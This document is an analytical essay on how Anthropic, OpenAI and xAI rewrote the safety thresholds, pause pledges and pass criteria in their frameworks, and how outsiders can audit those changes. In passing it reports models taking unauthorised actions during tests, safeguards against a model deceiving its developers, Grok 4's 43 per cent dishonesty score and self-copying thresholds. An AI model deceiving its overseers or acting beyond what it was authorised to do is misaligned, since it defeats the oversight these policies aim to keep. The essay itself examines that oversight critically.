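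In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will delay until it matches them.

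Anthropic's policy contains no promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. That situation may well be the most likely one. Anthropic thinks pausing alone would then do harm, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

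The earlier pledge had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 stated that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes this point in defence of the new version, but concedes that it was easy to think the commitment was binding. The new version still changed the default, since Anthropic previously had to pause unless it invoked an exception, whereas it can now continue unless one of the two situations applies.

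Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause. Version 2.2 of the policy required ASL-3 security at that threshold, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report of that kind for Opus 4.6 anyway. The next threshold had a requirement that was harder to meet, protection against theft by state-level attackers, and a pause to build that protection could have been long.

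*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep misleads people who rely on it, though a company that withdraws the promise early also avoids finding out whether it would have kept it.

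### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other threshold. In version 2.2, the higher of the two thresholds in this area was a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute, defined as about two years' growth in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year.

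Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the rate of progress. This is harder to double, because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. Anthropic's update page says the revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the policy's own change log mentions "some substantive changes".

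The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI tools double the rate of progress but only restore its earlier pace. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year before AI tools mattered, but would now grow only threefold without them, because companies can no longer expand their data centres as quickly. If AI tools bring growth back to ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, since each year brings two years of growth at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9). This does not meet the threshold in version 3.4, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In this example, that would mean 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

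Both revisions used the reading that a model is less likely to meet, so they loosened the criterion for anyone who had read it the other way. Anthropic argues that the threshold was always meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that there is less reason to expect this when the overall pace of progress is steady. That is plausible, but a company in which AI does half the research may be harder for people to supervise even if progress is steady. The policy covers part of that risk under a separate threshold for AI systems with extensive access to sensitive work.

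The wording mattered within months. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, which is exactly the threshold in version 3.4. Whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold also depends on a forecast of further acceleration.

The wording of a rewritten threshold sometimes doesn't show whether it has become tighter or looser. In version 2.2, a model reached the higher weapons threshold if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Since a revision in May 2026, a model reaches it if it can give a well-funded team what the team would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists to provide. The new threshold seems tighter because replacing one specialist sounds easier than matching a whole programme, but it also counts only weapons that could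 do at least as much harm as Covid-19, which makes it looser. Determining the overall effect would require applying both versions to the same model.

### OpenAI and xAI

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI already had reason to expect that safeguards would soon be necessary. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment that versions of models like deep research, a tool it launched that February, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats when the models were tested without safeguards.

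Writing such a clause in advance is better than inventing an exception after a rival acts, and because OpenAI must announce when it uses the clause, doing so counts as an amendment. However, the clause leaves far more undecided than an adaptive clinical trial does, because the only minimum it sets for safeguards is the rival's level, and OpenAI itself assesses the effect on risk.

The same framework led to a dispute in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as reaching the "High" level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework then required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. It alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks.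 OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that combine high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

This is an example of changing how a word is read, one of the seven listed ways to get a failing model through. If OpenAI had always understood the framework the way it described, it applied an existing criterion that it had worded badly. If it adopted that reading only when the model was ready, it loosened the criterion without editing the text. An internal note dated before the tests could show which of these happened. Outsiders had only the published wording, which both sides relied on.

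xAI's limit on dishonesty raises no such question of wording because it is a number. Under the Risk Management Framework that xAI published on 20 August 2025, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In a document of the same date, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4, which it had released in July. It therefore presumably knew the score when it published the limit, and Grok 4's pass is no evidence that the limit constrained anyone.

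xAI may not have chosen 50 per cent to fit Grok 4, and a later model could still exceed the limit. But it is hard to see why a model would be dangerous at 50 per cent but not at 49. METR also quotes the framework describing its thresholds as ones xAI "may utilize".

### Whether limits moved when they began to bind

Companies defend these revisions by pointing to how little anyone knew in 2023. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the original level warranted ASL-3 safeguards. A company that kept such a threshold only for consistency would have its security staff working on the wrong problem.

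Anthropic also argues that its policy worked where the goal was achievable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the 2026 rewrite, the company credits the ASL-3 requirement with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and reports that other developers adopted similar policies within months. The filters are some evidence that a published requirement can change what a company does, even if the company later changes the requirement.

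Critics point to the timing. Anthropic narrowed the insider rule days before it first had to meet it, and dropped the pledge to pause as models approached thresholds that would have required much more expensive security. But when launches are frequent, a revision shortly before one is weak evidence that the launch prompted it. If a company releases an important model every two months, a revision made on a random day has nearly a one-in-four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. The timing of the insider change is stronger evidence than most, because the first use of ASL-3 was a one-time event.

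Anthropic has tightened its policy as well as loosened it. It added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, introduced regular risk reports in 2026, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Most of the tightening since the start of 2026 concerned what the company must report and who may review it, while the largest loosening concerned what it must do when safeguards are not ready. Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's models but can be less sure how the company will respond to what they learn.

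None of the logged changes reversed a verdict that Anthropic had already announced. A reversal would have been more serious than revising the policy for future models, because people may have relied on the verdict and everyone involved would have known the result. However, a company can also revise its policy after testing a model internally but before releasing it. Such a revision can appear to apply only to future models and still decide the verdict on the one already tested. The change log dates each entry but does not name the first model that each new rule governs. If it also gave that name and the date when testing of the model began, readers could distinguish these revisions from ones made before testing.

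### Models held back without a published limit

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. At the end of 2025, its Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of these categories limits how often a model may exceed its instructions, so OpenAI appears to have made a judgement about one model rather than applied a published threshold.

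Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public models, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic changed its assessment in response to new evidence and kept the same scale, which is how the process should work, although "low" has no agreed meaning.

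After its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet "exit criteria". These are similar to a pass criterion, and publishing them at the start of a pause would let outsiders judge whether a company had ended it too early.

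On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training the next one. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, and Amodei called the delays costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the six-week delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular risk. By that account, no model had failed a test. KTVU quotes him as wanting the company to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", which suggests the delay went beyond what Anthropic's existing rules required.

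The pause also complicates the argument for version 3.0. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause because pausing alone might make the world less safe, and nine months later it paused alone. The two are compatible, since a six-week pause sets a company back far less than an open-ended one, and version 3.1 had stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it chose. But the episode shows that a company can pause at least briefly without waiting for its rivals, so it could commit in its policy to a pause of fixed length.

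Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. This rule sets a specific period and was public before the models it will govern. It would be closer to a pass criterion if it also specified which findings during those 14 days would extend the wait.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, because its update page links to all the older ones. By May 2026 the page also provided redlines, copies that mark every insertion and deletion, for four versions, but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. Anthropic has slightly weakened its promise to give notice of changes. In version 2.2 it promised to publish a new version before it took effect, but in version 3.4 it promised only to publish it by the effective date. The change log does not list this difference.

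A company can alter its own archive, so copies held by others are better evidence of what its earlier policies contained. METR first compared three safety policies in August 2024. The December 2025 edition of its comparison quotes long passages from twelve, with version numbers and often page numbers. If a developer later altered an old file, readers could detect the change by checking the file against these quotations. The Midas Project also keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' policies.

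Anthropic arranges two kinds of outside review, but neither has the specific task of checking whether a change to the company's policy helped a model that was already in testing. In one, external reviewers assess whether a risk report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, and whether Anthropic had good grounds for what it removed from the public version. The other, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

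California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No regulator has to approve the change, and because the 30 days run from the change, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model and give its reasons afterwards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely.

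The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to record each update to their safety framework with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. They must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office holds a copy, as an ethics committee does for a clinical trial. The code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define another. Article 9(8) of the EU's AI Act legally requires testing against thresholds defined in advance, but only for high-risk systems.

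These duties may not apply to the documents that people usually compare. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If the legal duty to justify a change applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could revise the better-known policy without giving a reason, although it has promised to log every difference. An auditor therefore needs the version history of both documents and should check whether a threshold that changed in one also changed in the other.
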